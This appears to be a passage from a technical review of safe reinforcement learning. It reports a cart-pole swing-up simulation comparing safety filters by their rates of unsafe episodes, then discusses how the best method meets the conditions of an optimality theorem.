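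The only test of the filter was a simulation of a cart with a swinging pole. The learner had to swing the pole up, but the cart could not go more than 1.5 m from the centre, and a forbidden range of angles made only a clockwise swing safe. At the end of each 15 s episode, the cart had to be in a region 30 cm wide, almost at rest, with the pole hanging down.

| Training method | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|
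| No filter | 99.4% |
| Filter that only avoids failure | 0.56% |
| Filter that also returns to the target | 0.07% |
| The same, with each episode starting where the last one ended | 0% |

The figures are averages over five seeds. The simulator did not penalize entering an unsafe region, so the unfiltered learner had no incentive to avoid one, and its 99.4% is weak evidence about learners that receive a penalty. Comparing the two kinds of filter is more useful. Both kept nearly every episode safe, but only the new one reliably brought the cart back. All the learners earned similar rewards over the first 10 s of each episode, before the cart's return began to dominate.

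The method in the last row removes the need for a person to reset the system. It also meets one of the optimality theorem's conditions, that every episode begins in the safe set. The theorem also requires a fixed filter, which is harder to satisfy because near the deadline this filter rejects actions it would have accepted earlier from the same state. Including the remaining time in the state solves this, provided the learner can observe the clock. Begzadić and colleagues note that a policy trained this way still needs the filter after training.
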